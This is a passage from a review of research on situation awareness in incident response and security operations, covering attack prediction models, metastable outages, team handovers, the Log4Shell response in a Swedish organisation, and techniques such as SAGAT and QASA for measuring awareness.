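Other recent research on outages focuses less on engineers' reasoning. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examines serious incidents through six factors, including detection time and how well tools supported the response, but what engineers believed at the time is not among them. *ARGUS* (2026) includes interviews with six on-call engineers, but the interviews are about an AI diagnosis tool.

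### Hindsight

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was. This hindsight bias could distort any account written after an outage, because the writer knows which clue mattered, unlike the responders at the time. An official review of an outage at the Australian telephone company Optus called it "astounding" that people could overlook alerts because they related to an ongoing equipment upgrade. In *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a blogger replies that alerts are often ambiguous when they arrive, and that the review does not show whether these were.

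Research that relies on incident reports has the same problem. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), for example, used reports from several organizations without information about how people wrote them.

Process tracing answers part of the objection, because many of its records were made during the event. What the Etsy engineers learned about the blog at 1:36 could not have influenced their discussion of a featured shop at 1:24. Logs of the graphs that people opened can also separate errors of perception, where nobody opened the graph that held the answer, from errors of comprehension, where someone opened it and drew the wrong conclusion.

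But the researcher still knows how the outage ended. The summary of Allspaw's thesis calls the discovery of the slow sidebar request at 1:18 a "key observation", but it was key only because of what the engineers found later. A researcher who didn't know the cause might have marked a different moment. Cued recall has a similar weakness, since an engineer who rereads his own messages also knows what happened next. The records also have gaps. SNAFUcatchers note that people in the same room talk during an incident, and that usually nobody records these conversations.

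For Cloudflare, there is only the company's own account and a screenshot from the incident chat, with no process trace. The screenshot is good evidence that engineers suspected an attack, because they wrote those messages before they knew the cause. There is no such record of the moment they changed their minds.

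## Projection: predicting an attack's next step and an outage's course

Projection, level 3 of situation awareness, is anticipating what comes next. Cloudflare's engineers already understood what had caused their outage when they chose an old bot-detection file to end it. They still tested the file first to find out what it would do. Projection depends heavily on comprehension, since an engineer who still blamed an attacker would have made the wrong predictions.

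### Three predictions with one name

Researchers use "projection" to mean predicting what an adversary will do, what a system will do if nobody intervenes, or what it will do if the operator takes a particular action. The retailer's analyst predicted an adversary's behavior when she expected fraudulent orders. The engineer predicted the system's behavior when he calculated that the database would run out of connections. To decide whether to stop the autoscaler, he also had to predict what stopping it would do.

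Predicting an attack differs from predicting an outage because an adversary can change plans, especially after noticing the defenders. A defender who blocks an attacker's addresses has to predict both the fall in traffic and the attacker's response.

Predictions are hard to check when people act on them. If an engineer stops an autoscaler after a warning that the database will refuse the extra connections, nobody learns whether it would have refused them, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

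*Survey of Attack Projection, Prediction, and Forecasting in Cyber Security* (Husák, Komárková and colleagues, 2019) divides the field into four tasks: predicting the next step of an attack in progress, recognizing the attacker's final goal, predicting attacks that haven't started, and forecasting the security of a whole network. None of these tasks covers the effect of the defender's own actions, although some surveyed tools use predictions to choose a countermeasure.

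### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows the ways an attacker could reach a goal. Formally, it consists of a set of states S, a set of moves r between them, a set of starting states S₀ and a set of success states Sₛ. Each move is an action by the attacker, and an attack succeeds if its moves lead from a starting state to a success state. Phillips and Swiler introduced the idea in 1998.

Suppose an attacker on the internet can reach a company's payroll server by two routes:

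- By email: take over an employee's laptop (probability 0.5), then use it to log in to the payroll server (0.6). The route succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
- By web: break into the public web server (0.4), then get from there to the payroll server (0.3). The route succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

If the attacker tries both routes and they are independent, both fail with probability 0.70 × 0.88 = 0.616, so the attacker reaches the server with probability 1 − 0.616 = 0.384. Adding 0.30 and 0.12 would give 0.42, which counts twice the 0.036 chance that both routes work. Closing the email route lowers the risk to 0.12, while closing the web route lowers it only to 0.30, so the company should deal with email first.

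The result changes if the routes share a weakness. Suppose the web route works only when the email route would also work, perhaps because both rely on guessing the same administrator's password. The total risk is then 0.30, and closing the web route does not reduce it.

The numbers in this example are chances of success. In many of the graphs that Husák and colleagues describe, each number is instead the probability that the attacker will choose a move, which an analyst needs to predict the next step. An attacker might usually try the web server first because it is easy to find, even though email is the more dangerous route. Following the most likely move from each state can lead to a dead end, so some programs look for the complete path to a goal that has the highest probability.

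A Bayesian network also lets analysts update the probabilities as evidence arrives. In an example from the survey, an attacker is present with probability 0.70. If present, the attacker exploits a flaw in the file-transfer software with probability 0.85 and a flaw in the remote-login software with probability 0.70. Exploiting the remote-login flaw always gives control of the server, but exploiting only the file-transfer flaw does so with probability 0.65.

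- With no further evidence, the probability that the attacker gains control is 0.61.
- If an alert confirms that an attacker is present, it rises to 0.87.
- If the analyst then removes the remote-login flaw in time, it falls to 0.85 × 0.65 = 0.55.

Analysts can thus use the same network to predict what an attacker will achieve and what a repair would change. These predictions are only as good as the network's probabilities, which come from experts or past records. A figure such as 0.384 can look precise even when it was calculated by multiplying four guesses.

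### Learning from past attacks

Experts wrote the first libraries of attack plans by hand, which was slow, and the libraries needed constant updating. Later programs extracted common sequences from recorded alerts. One popular method, the hidden Markov model, assumes that an attack moves through stages that nobody can observe directly, such as attempt, progress and compromise. Each stage tends to produce certain alerts, so the program uses the alerts to estimate the current stage and predict the next one. The method can still work when sensors miss a step.

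Many of the methods in the survey were more than 90 percent accurate on prepared datasets, while those tested on live traffic mostly reached about 60 to 70 percent. The methods and attacks differed between the two groups, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy a program loses outside the laboratory. Accuracy also falls when a program must predict several steps in a row. If it predicts each step correctly 65 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets three consecutive steps right only 27 percent of the time.

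Husák and colleagues found several problems with the tests themselves:

- A popular dataset, DARPA 2000, was almost 20 years old.
- Common datasets didn't record what the attackers intended or which steps belonged together, so researchers could check a predicted next move but not a predicted plan.
- Researchers had no common metrics. If a program predicts the right attack on the wrong machine, or at the wrong time, it is unclear whether to count that as a success.

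Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of how useful a prediction is. One program's accuracy rose from 92.3 percent at the first step of an attack to 99.2 percent at the fifth, when the defender had less left to prevent. Analysts need time to respond, but only one group in the survey measured how much warning its predictions gave, and it claimed 39 minutes.

Husák, Jirsík and Yang (2020), in *Contemporary Issues and Challenges to Enable Cyber Situational Awareness for Network Security*, add that patterns learned in recent weeks or even days may not apply tomorrow, because networks and attackers keep changing. *Predictive methods in cyber defense* (2021), however, compares three methods on an alert-sharing platform and judges all of them ready for experimental use. The method that forecast the overall security situation was very accurate but gave no details of the events it predicted. For example,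 a forecast that tomorrow will have roughly as many attacks as today may well be right, but it gives an analyst little to act on.

### What an alert's aftermath reveals

A team led by Navodika Karunasingha looked at how much an analyst might gain from knowing what happens after an alert. In *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation*, the team used recordings of staged attacks from the Transparent Computing program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The recordings show in fine detail which programs ran, which files they touched and which machines they contacted. The researchers built three levels of information from them:

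- **Perception:** A program called Captain labels programs, files and connections by how trustworthy and confidential they are. The labels spread, so a file written by an untrusted program can become untrusted too. Captain raises an alert when the labels meet a rule for suspicious activity.
- **Comprehension:** A second program, Kairos, reconstructs the activity that led up to the alert. It then divides this activity into small graphs, each of which is a possible account of what was going on.
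- **Projection:** Kairos repeats the reconstruction with records that continue for 10 to 100 minutes after the alert.

At the third level, the software uses data on what actually happened after the alert, not a forecast, as Karunasingha and colleagues acknowledge. Their test therefore gives some idea of how useful a perfect forecast would be. An analyst could get the same information by waiting, but that would give the attacker another 40 minutes.

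An attack in one of the recordings shows why the extra time might help. An intruder broke in through a web server, installed malicious programs and tried to insert code into the software that handles remote logins, which made the machine unstable. One alert came late in the attack, when the earlier activity was already strong evidence of an intrusion. Another came early, after little more than a short-lived program and some failed connections, which could have been innocent. Only the later activity made it clear that this alert was part of an attack.

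Because analysts can't check every alert, the researchers tested how well a trained model could rank the real ones near the top. The model learned from alerts that belonged to known attacks and treated the rest as unknown, since nobody had confirmed they were harmless. It gave an alert a high score if at least one of its small graphs looked malicious. For comparison, they also ranked alerts by Kairos's scores for how unusual the activity was.

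They trained and tested the model on different days in two datasets, CADETS and THEIA. The counts below follow from the shares they report. In the test, CADETS had seven real alerts and THEIA apparently had four.

| Dataset | Ranking method | Records used | Real alerts in top 5 | Real alerts in top 20 | Mean rank of real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Better unusualness score | Up to the alert | 2 | 4 | 17.6 |
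| CADETS | Trained model | Up to the alert | 3 | 5 | 13.6 |
| CADETS | Trained model | 60 minutes longer | 3 | 5 | 12.6 |
| THEIA | Better unusualness score | Up to the alert | 0 | 1 | 95.0 |
| THEIA | Trained model | Up to the alert | 3 | 3 | 22.0 |
| THEIA | Trained model | 40 minutes longer | 2 | 4 | 8.5 |

Karunasingha and colleagues conclude that comprehension substantially improves the ranking. However, the trained model and the unusualness scores both used the reconstructed activity, so the gain may come mostly from the training. Captain doesn't score its alerts, so the researchers never ranked alerts on perception alone and can't tell from this experiment how much comprehension adds to it.

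The later records had mixed effects. On THEIA, the mean rank of the real alerts improved from 22.0 to 8.5, but an analyst with time for only five alerts would have found two real ones instead of three. If there were four real alerts, most of the improvement came from one of them. With three in the top five and a mean rank of 22, the fourth must have ranked between 76 and 82 before the later records moved it into the top 20. On CADETS, the mean rank improved only from 13.6 to 12.6.

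Longer records didn't steadily improve the ranking either. The researchers chose 60 and 40 minutes to match the documented lengths of the attacks, which a SOC wouldn't know in advance. They also limited the THEIA test to alerts raised during the attack. This saved computing time, but it removed many false alerts that might have ranked near the top.

No human analyst took part, so the study can't show whether any of this information helps a person anticipate an attack. Projection would have required an analyst to expect the events in the later records before they happened. An analyst who reads those records afterward is perceiving and comprehending a newer situation.

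### Outages that outlast their trigger

A failure usually ends when its trigger goes away, and on-call engineers naturally predict that it will. That prediction is wrong for a metastable failure, in which a feedback loop keeps a service down after the trigger has gone.

Retries often create such a loop. Suppose the retailer's database can process 1,000 login attempts a second and customers start 700 logins a second. The app waits two seconds for an answer, then retries up to twice. Someone then runs a large sales report that halves the database's capacity for a minute.

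1. The database can now process only 500 attempts a second, so the queue grows by 200 a second. After five seconds, a new attempt has to wait two seconds, and attempts start to time out.
2. Within a few more seconds, the app is sending every login three times. The load rises to 700 × 3 = 2,100 attempts a second.
3. When the report finishes, about 85,000 attempts are waiting. The database is back to its full capacity of 1,000 attempts a second.
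4. The load is still 2,100 a second, so the queue keeps growing, now by 1,100 a second. The database is busy answering attempts that the app has already abandoned, and almost nobody can log in.

With retries on, the queue starts to shrink only if customers start fewer than 1,000 / 3 ≈ 333 logins a second. An engineer who remembers that the service handled 700 a second all week would therefore be wrong to expect it to recover when the report finishes. Between 333 and 1,000 logins a second, the service can be either healthy or stuck, depending on what happened earlier, so current demand is not enough to predict what it will do.

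The dashboard may make this harder to see. The database is processing 1,000 attempts a second, more than on a normal evening, so a graph of completed work looks good. The retries are also easy to overlook because the app's developers presumably added them to make logins more reliable.

The engineer also has to predict the effect of each possible repair. Adding login servers won't help either. If she turns off retries as soon as the report finishes, the load drops to 700 a second and the queue shrinks by 300 a second, so it clears in about five minutes. If she first waits ten minutes for the service to recover, the queue grows to about 745,000 and takes 41 minutes to clear. She could end the outage almost at once by turning off retries and deleting the queue, if she realizes that nearly everything in it is useless.

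The login backlog at Cloudflare also outlasted the original fault, although the company's account doesn't establish that it was a metastable failure.

### Tools for trying out an action

A display that calculated the effect of turning off retries would have saved the engineer some arithmetic. Few displays for cyber situation awareness have offered such projections. Of the 54 publications from 2003 to 2020 that Jiang and colleagues reviewed, 29 supported comprehension and only ten supported projection.

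Several of the ten let users ask what would happen if they took a given action. In one, an analyst chooses an attack's starting point and target machine, then sees how a software patch would change the result. Another lists possible responses and shows how much each would reduce the risk to devices on the network. Jiang and colleagues count both "What will happen next?" and "What can I do?" as projection, so a display that only compared responses would also qualify.

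The ten publications gave little evidence that their displays worked. Two gave none, and four offered only demonstrations or toy examples. For one of the better-tested designs, 104 experts gave their opinions after a three-hour live demonstration, but only 12 of them were real users of the system. An expert who likes a display after a demonstration may still predict badly with it during an attack.

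Without such tools, people have to make most predictions themselves. In *A Survey on Threat Situation Awareness Systems*, Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues (2021) write that experts still handled higher-level awareness manually, which was slow and prone to error. The accuracy figures for attack forecasting measure programs, so they don't show how often a SOC's own analysts are right. A simulation can test a person's projection more fairly. A researcher could pause a simulation of the retailer's outage just before the sales report finishes, ask the engineer whether logins will recover, and then resume it to check the answer.

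## Awareness spread across teams

At 14:10 on the day of the retailer's attack, the analyst knew about the flood of failed logins and the engineer knew that the account database was close to its limit. Together they could have explained the slow service, but neither knew what the other knew. Testing each person's awareness separately would hardly have exposed this problem, since each knew most of what their own screens could show.

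Researchers describe awareness among several people in three ways. Team awareness, Endsley's term, is the degree to which each member has the knowledge their role requires. Shared awareness is the overlap between what the members know. Distributed awareness is the combined knowledge spread across people and tools, so it can include a fact recorded only in a log.

### A handover at 22:00

The retailer's analyst finishes her shift at 22:00. She tells her replacement that the attack was credential stuffing, that 120 customers have to choose new passwords, and that she blocked the 9,000 addresses at 14:30. She forgets to tell him that the block expires after twelve hours, at 02:30. The expiry time is in the firewall's settings, which he has no reason to open.

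If an analyst ending her shift tells her replacement nine of the ten facts she knows about an attack, their shared awareness is high. Team awareness is poor, because the missing fact is the one he will need during his shift, the time when the firewall's block on the attackers expires. Distributed awareness is complete because the firewall stores that time, yet the attackers can return at 02:31 without anyone expecting them.

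A small overlap in what people know can be harmless. The night analyst doesn't need to know how many database connections each login server opens, and the engineer doesn't need the names of the 120 customers. People can also share a false belief. If the day analyst had believed the block was permanent and said so, the two analysts would have agreed and still been surprised when it ended.

People who work together for long enough can sometimes leave things unsaid. *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics* (Rajivan, 2014), an Arizona State University dissertation, cites early research in which expert teams could often coordinate without talking, which the researchers attributed to shared mental models. A night analyst who knew that the retailer's blocks always last twelve hours could work out the expiry time himself.

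### Analysts who work side by side

SOC analysts may share an office without working as a team. In 2012 Champion, Rajivan, Cooke and Jariwala reported on surveys and interviews with analysts and other experts from military and private organizations. As Rajivan recounts, they found loose groups of people who cooperated little. Some analysts had to process an alert every two minutes, which left little time to talk. Employers also gave analysts bonuses and promotions for attacks they detected alone, which gave them a reason to keep useful clues to themselves.

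In 2013, Rajivan and colleagues tested how rewards affect teams of three sorting simulated alerts under time pressure. They encouraged some teams to work together and others to work individually, and rewarded them accordingly. In both conditions, participants could pass an unfamiliar alert to a teammate or look up how to analyze it. The teams rewarded for working together did better on new and difficult alerts. Rajivan warns that cooperating on every alert might lower performance, because the easy ones don't justify the effort.

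The researchers had trained each member of a team differently, so everyone had something to offer. Rajivan notes that real groups of analysts usually have similar knowledge, and they may gain less from asking each other. In a computer simulation by the same researchers, simulated analysts who looked for partners with different skills solved more alerts than those who looked for partners like themselves. This result is almost built into the simulation, though, since a partner with the same skills has little to teach.

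### Evidence that only one person has

Even people who want to cooperate may discuss the wrong evidence. Groups tend to talk about what most members already know and neglect what only one of them knows, which is called the information-pooling bias. Researchers have observed it in medical and military teams and in juries. Rajivan's main experiment tested whether it also affects people piecing together a cyber attack.

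He recruited 30 teams of three around a university campus and trained them in the basics of networks and attacks. Each participant received eight short reports of attacks on a fictional network, studied them for ten minutes, and then discussed them with the other two for 25. The team's task was to identify attacks that spanned several parts of the network. Each person's reports were of three kinds:

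- Four described attacks that also appeared in at least one teammate's reports.
- Two were pieces of two larger attacks. Each larger attack had three pieces, one per person, so the team had to combine them to recognize it.
- Two had no connection to anything else.

Experimenters listening to the discussion clicked a button whenever someone mentioned a report. In the first round, when every team used PowerPoint slides, 63 percent of mentions were of the shared attacks and 16 percent of the pieces that only one person had. The other 21 percent were of the unconnected reports, perhaps because a piece of a larger attack also looks unconnected until somebody finds the other pieces.

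These percentages make the bias look larger than it was. Of each team's 24 reports, twelve described shared attacks and six were single pieces. If team members had read out each report once, shared attacks would have made up half the mentions and single pieces a quarter. The teams mentioned shared attacks almost four times as often as single pieces overall, but about twice as often per report.

In the second round, ten teams kept the slides, ten used a wiki, and ten used a display Rajivan had designed to counter the bias. The display showed each report as a card and drew lines between related cards. It greyed out cards the team had discussed for a while, and participants could hide cards they had finished with.

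| Tool in the second round | Mentions of shared attacks | Mentions of single pieces | Single pieces detected, apparently out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 63% | 19% | 1.8 |
| Wiki | 67% | 17% | 0.8 |
| Purpose-built display | 50% | 30% | 3.7 |

The wiki let participants look up one another's reports, but those teams did no better than the teams with slides, so lack of access to the evidence was apparently not the problem. Teams with the display divided their attention much more evenly and detected more of the single pieces, but they detected shared attacks about as well as the other teams. They reported no more mental workload than the others.

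Rajivan assigned the links between cards by hand, using the scenario he had written, so teams with the display saw correct connections that the other teams had to discover. Software in a real SOC would miss some links and suggest false ones, but the experiment included no wrong lines. The design also can't separate the effect of the lines from the effects of greying out and hiding cards. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that novices neglect information only one of them has, and weaker evidence that a display like this would help working analysts.

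### Log4Shell in a Swedish organization

Rajivan's participants sat together with all the evidence, but people in a large organization first have to find out who has it. Security Management's *The Long Tail of Log4j* reports that on 9 December 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba warned the Apache Software Foundation that people were discussing a vulnerability he had reported in Log4j. Java programs use this open-source library to write their logs. The vulnerability, soon known as Log4Shell, let an attacker run code on a victim's server. In Sweden, Krisinformation.se's *New IT vulnerability affects many* told organizations to find their vulnerable systems, update them or turn them off, and look for traces of an attack.

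*Log4Shell from the inside* (Andreasson, 2026) describes how one large public organization handled the Log4Shell vulnerability. The organization provides essential services and has subsidiaries, several departments, an IT service department and a separate computer emergency response team (CERT). Andreasson and three colleagues interviewed ten staff members, from the CERT's technical lead to the IT director. They also used the CERT's emails, its situation summaries and timelines that staff drew up afterward.

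News reached the organization through several people at once:

- Thursday: The CERT's technical lead hears of a possible vulnerability from a colleague elsewhere.
- Friday: Trusted outside sources say it may be critical. The CERT sends out a warning with instructions for reducing the risk.
- Saturday: Different outside sources contact several other members of staff. A supplier says that the vulnerability "has been exploited". The technical lead searches the logs and sets up alerts for attacks.
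- Sunday: A task force meets under the service department's incident management. The department starts listing servers with the vulnerable software, and the CERT starts scanning for it.
- Monday: The CERT begins meeting four times a day. It retracts Friday's advice because more versions of Log4j have turned out to be vulnerable.
- From Tuesday: One subsidiary finishes its scans and finds nothing. The CERT manager learns that the supplier had the vulnerable software but that nobody had exploited it.

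The CERT produced a common operational picture at each of its meetings. This military term means a display or document that gives everyone the same account of a situation. It is distinct from awareness because people can ignore or misread it. Staff adapted the picture as it passed from the CERT manager to the chief information security officer and then to the IT director. The task force held its own meetings, and the list of checked systems kept growing. *Cyber situation awareness during an emerging cyberthreat*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, reports that teams worked from different perspectives because no common picture covered the whole organization.

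A single picture could not have solved everything. If it had included the supplier's claim on Saturday, more people would have held the same false belief, so it would have needed to show who made the claim and whether anyone had confirmed it. Friday's advice posed a related danger, because an administrator who read it but missed Monday's retraction might have thought his servers were safe.

Different roles also need different details. The IT director has to decide how many people to assign, while an administrator needs the exact version number on each server. Andreasson, Artman and colleagues (2026) write in *Four personas in search of cyber situation awareness* that the variety of roles among public-sector security staff is still poorly understood. Andreasson's doctoral thesis, *Cyber situation awareness and common operational pictures* (2025), includes a study that used video prototypes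 to explore what staff need from a common operational picture. Sorting the incoming news also takes substantial work. Kaufhold, Riebe and colleagues (2024) report in *'We Do Not Have the Capacity to Monitor All Media'* that emergency response teams struggle with the growing volume and uneven quality of public information about threats.

The Log4Shell study covers one organization, and its interviews depend on memory, although the CERT's emails and pictures date from the event. Staff found no sign that anyone had exploited the vulnerability there. The case therefore shows that awareness was fragmented, but it can't show how much harm this would have caused in a real attack or whether a common picture would have prevented that harm.

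### The cost of bringing people in

On-call engineers also have to spread awareness while they work, which takes attention away from the repair. Laura Maguire, who studied outages as a member of the SNAFUcatchers consortium, calls this extra mental effort the cost of coordination. In the outage that opens her 2019 ACM Queue article, the responders had proposed eight explanations and discarded five within seven minutes of a user's first question about errors. Within ten minutes, there were ten responders, and they had also contacted the support teams of three other services and a channel of 4,700 users.

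To add one more person, somebody has to notice that the team needs help, decide which skill is missing, find out who is available, contact that person, wait, prepare a summary and arrange access to the tools. If six colleagues join the retailer's engineer one at a time and each needs a three-minute briefing, he spends 18 minutes of the outage repeating what he knows.

Incident command is meant to relieve him of this by making coordination the commander's job. Maguire thinks this can work in slow or predictable incidents, but she argues that in fast ones the commander becomes a bottleneck. The commander has to follow the details closely enough to anticipate trouble while also directing everyone else, and each task takes time from the other. In her talk *How Many Is Too Much*, Maguire goes further and hints that listeners will probably want to rethink the need for a commander.

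Google reserves its incident protocol for complex or open-ended problems, the kind in which Maguire expects a commander to struggle. Her article draws on observed cases and earlier research on coordination. It doesn't compare similar outages with and without a commander, so it gives a plausible reason for delays but no estimate of their size. Even without a commander, someone would still have to brief people who join the response.

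When the main channel gets too busy, responders often move to a private one to think without interruption. Maguire considers this a sensible way of coping, although reviews after an outage tend to describe it as a breach of discipline and companies try to stop it. The private channel protects the awareness of the people diagnosing the problem but reduces the awareness they share with everyone else. She recommends allowing these private groups and helping them report their progress to the main response.

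Shared logs are only a limited help. A chat channel keeps a full record, which researchers find useful afterward, but a newcomer has to scroll through many messages to find out which explanations are still being considered. The live incident document that reliability engineers recommend should be quicker to read if somebody keeps it current. Updating it adds coordination work, though, and the busiest people usually have the newest information.

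According to Maguire's summary of research on NASA's space shuttle mission control, the communication technology there let people coming from off duty catch up with little burden on the controllers handling the problem. They could watch and listen before they had any specific responsibility. If the retailer's night analyst had listened to the last hour of the day shift, he might have heard about the twelve-hour limit. Newcomers have less to overhear on teams that work remotely and mostly type, especially if those teams use private channels.

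### Whether a system can be aware

In *Understanding Situation Awareness in SOCs, A Systematic Literature Review*, Ofte and Katsikas propose studying SOCs through distributed awareness, a theory they associate with Neville Stanton and colleagues. The theory applies to the whole system of people and tools. Ofte and Katsikas hope it can connect research on human thinking with the design of the complicated technology in a SOC.

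The proposal suits the Log4Shell case well. The supplier's false claim came from outside the organization, and the people who acted on it may all have reasoned sensibly from what they had heard. A researcher who examined them one by one could miss the miscommunication between the supplier and the organization. The proposal also suits Rajivan's wiki teams, whose members had all the evidence between them. They detected most of the shared attacks but few of the pieces that only one member had. This pattern is easier to see by following the evidence than by testing each person.

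Husák and colleagues, however, hold that only people have knowledge of a situation. In the handover, counting the firewall's settings as awareness would mean that the SOC knew the block would expire at 02:30 even though none of its analysts on duty did, and a manager could take that as reassurance. Nobody is sure how to measure this kind of awareness either, as Tyworth and colleagues conceded.

Nancy Cooke, who supervised Rajivan's dissertation, offers another way to study a team without attributing awareness to its tools. In her theory of interactive team cognition, a team's thinking takes place in the interactions between its members. Rajivan's count of which reports people mentioned is a simple measure of these interactions, though it misses what people understand but don't say.

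With Ofte and Katsikas's bridge, researchers can use the distributed approach to trace where a fact was stored, who could have seen it and how it moved, without having to believe that a firewall is aware. They can keep the word "aware" for the people who knew the fact. This narrower version is easier to check than the full theory. For the retailer, a researcher would ask whether the night analyst knew at 02:00 that the block was about to end, and if he didn't, why the expiry time never left the firewall. Supporters of the full theory might object that the narrower version gives up its central claim, that awareness belongs to the system as a whole.

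## How situation awareness in software operations is measured

Anyone who measures situation awareness has to find out what people know without telling them where to look. If someone had asked the retailer's night analyst at 02:00 whether the block on the attackers was about to end, he would probably have checked the firewall's settings, and his answer wouldn't have shown whether he knew before he was asked. Researchers developed most of their techniques with pilots, soldiers and medical staff, and have only begun to try them on people who defend networks.

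### Five techniques

The table shows how five techniques would work on the retailer's engineer in an exercise that recreates the slow logins.

| Technique | What happens to the engineer |
|---|---|
| Freeze probes (SAGAT) | His screens go blank, and he answers "How many database connections are in use?" from memory |
| Real-time probes (SPAM) | His screens stay on. He hears "Ready?", accepts when he has a moment, and answers "Is the database closer to its limit than five minutes ago?" |
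| Self-rating (SART) | After the exercise, he rates from 1 to 7 how well he understood the situation |
| Observer rating (SABARS) | A senior engineer watches him and rates from 1 to 5 how well he checks an explanation before acting on it |
| True/false probes (QASA) | He reads "The login servers are short of processing power", answers true or false, and says how sure he is |

For SAGAT, researchers work out what a person in the role needs to know, often by goal-directed task analysis, and write questions for all three levels. They then stop the simulation without warning, ask the questions, and compare the answers with the actual state of the simulation. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) recommend at least two or three freezes at random times, three to six minutes apart, with 10 to 15 questions in each and no freeze longer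 than two minutes. Fifteen questions in two minutes leave eight seconds for each, which is enough to pick a number but not to explain how an intruder got in. Moens and colleagues also advise against adding up the scores for the three levels. A total would not show whether an engineer had noticed the relevant information but failed to understand it.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures awareness without stopping the task. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, describes a version for air traffic control in which a researcher telephones the controller with a question. The time the controller takes to pick up indicates workload, and the time she takes to answer correctly indicates awareness. By this standard, a controller who can find a fact quickly counts as aware even if she doesn't remember it.

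In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people give their own ratings on ten scales, such as how complex the situation was and how much mental capacity they had to spare. A shorter version has three ratings, and the usual score is understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention). Suppose the hurried engineer, pleased with his rollback, rates his understanding 6, the demand 3 and the supply 5. His score is 6 − (3 − 5) = 8. The analyst who found the 120 stolen accounts had a harder afternoon and gives ratings of 5, 6 and 4, for a score of 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. The engineer scores higher even though the analyst had better situation awareness, partly because he had less to do.

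This problem appears to be common. According to Moens and colleagues, most studies found no significant correlation between SART and probes, while some found that self-ratings rose with confidence. Evangelopoulou and Johnson, in *Empirical Framework for Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques in Network Defense*, mention a small earlier study in which people rated their own expertise in network monitoring and then matched images and videos with attacks. The self-described experts made more mistakes than everyone else, although participants had rated their expertise rather than their awareness of a particular situation.

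Observers can rate situation awareness in the field without interrupting anyone. Experts use the Situation Awareness Behavioral Rating Scale (SABARS) to rate 28 behaviors, originally in infantry platoon leaders and later in SOC operators. Moens and colleagues found one study, of 14 infantry participants, in which SABARS ratings correlated positively with SAGAT scores. An analyst silently reading a log looks much the same whether or not she understands it. A similar difficulty may explain why observers in healthcare often agree less about awareness than about other skills, such as communication.

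Eye trackers have a similar weakness, because a person can look at a number without taking it in. They are therefore mainly useful for measuring perception. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation.

### Scoring true and false statements

In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018) mix false statements with true ones, because a person who answers "true" every time would get all the true ones right. They score the answers with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people can tell true statements from false ones and how readily they accept a statement as true. The d′ that Dutt and colleagues calculated for their simulated analyst comes from the same theory.

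Suppose an analyst reads 40 statements about which servers an intruder controls, 20 of them true and 20 false. She accepts 16 of the true ones (hits) and 6 of the false ones (false alarms). The function z turns each rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle:

- Hit rate: 16 / 20 = 0.80, and z(0.80) = 0.842
- False-alarm rate: 6 / 20 = 0.30, and z(0.30) = −0.524
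- Sensitivity: d′ = 0.842 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.37
- Bias: c = −(0.842 − 0.524) / 2 ≈ −0.16

A d′ of 0 would mean she was guessing, so her 1.37 shows a moderate ability to tell true statements from false ones. Her negative c means she leans slightly towards accepting statements.

A colleague accepts 12 of the true statements and only 2 of the false ones. Both analysts judge 30 of the 40 statements correctly, and his d′ of 1.53 is close to hers, but his bias is +0.51. If they acted on their beliefs, she would disconnect six healthy servers and leave the intruder on four, while he would disconnect two and leave the intruder on eight, a difference that the percentage of correct answers doesn't show.

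Edgar and colleagues prefer two other measures, A′ for sensitivity and B″ for bias. If H is the hit rate and F the lower false-alarm rate, then:

A′ = 0.5 + [(H − F)² + (H − F)] / (4H − 4HF)

For the first analyst, this is 0.5 + 0.75 / 2.24 ≈ 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Edgar and colleagues say they chose this measure mainly because d′ has no value when someone accepts every true statement, since z(1) is infinite, and because d′ is less stable when there are few statements. If the analyst had recognized one more true statement, her d′ would have risen from 1.37 to 1.56. With only ten true and ten false statements and the same starting rates, recognizing one more would have raised it to 1.81.

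They set an absolute minimum of 20 statements per scenario and recommend as many as possible. Even with 40 statements, the first analyst's d′ has a rough 95 percent range of 0.5 to 2.2, which is too wide to tell which of the two analysts was more aware. Researchers can get a steadier figure by averaging over many people, but that would not help a manager rank the members of a SOC.

Edgar and colleagues suggest making a false statement wrong by slightly more than the acceptable error. If a pilot should know her altitude to within 50 meters, the statement should be off by 51. For a simulated factory fire, a senior fire officer wrote 42 statements and two firefighters rated their importance. Edgar and colleagues then tried the statements on 35 serving firefighters and kept 31 of the statements. One they dropped said that there was "only a small amount of storage". Only about 10 percent of the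 firefighters answered it correctly, far fewer than would have by guessing, and they may have disagreed with the officer about what counted as small.

In the same trial, people who answered one statement correctly were no more likely to answer the others correctly. The index of internal consistency, which is close to 1 when all the statements measure the same thing, was −0.01. Edgar and colleagues leave open whether it should be higher. The result is unsurprising if awareness of a fire is a collection of separate facts, but then a single score for awareness combines largely unrelated things.

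QASA also asks people how sure they are of each answer, from "guess" to "certain". For the retailer, an engineer's confidence could matter as much as the answer. An engineer who wrongly blames the new release for the slowdown, but is unsure, will probably check before rolling it back.

### The case for SAGAT

Moens and colleagues bring together 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. Only one of the reviews is about cybersecurity, and 26 of the 38 tools have been used with healthcare staff. Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the best current practice, mainly because it has the most evidence.

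Much of that evidence concerns sensitivity, meaning the share of studies in which a technique detected a difference that the researchers expected, such as one between two displays. (This is unrelated to d′.) SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, compared with 64 percent for SPAM. SAGAT's share was 94 percent in the 64 studies that used it as intended and about 80 percent in the other 88, so shortcuts seem to make it less sensitive, though it still detects most expected differences. However, some of those studies had too few participants, and a small study is more likely to miss a difference whatever technique it uses.

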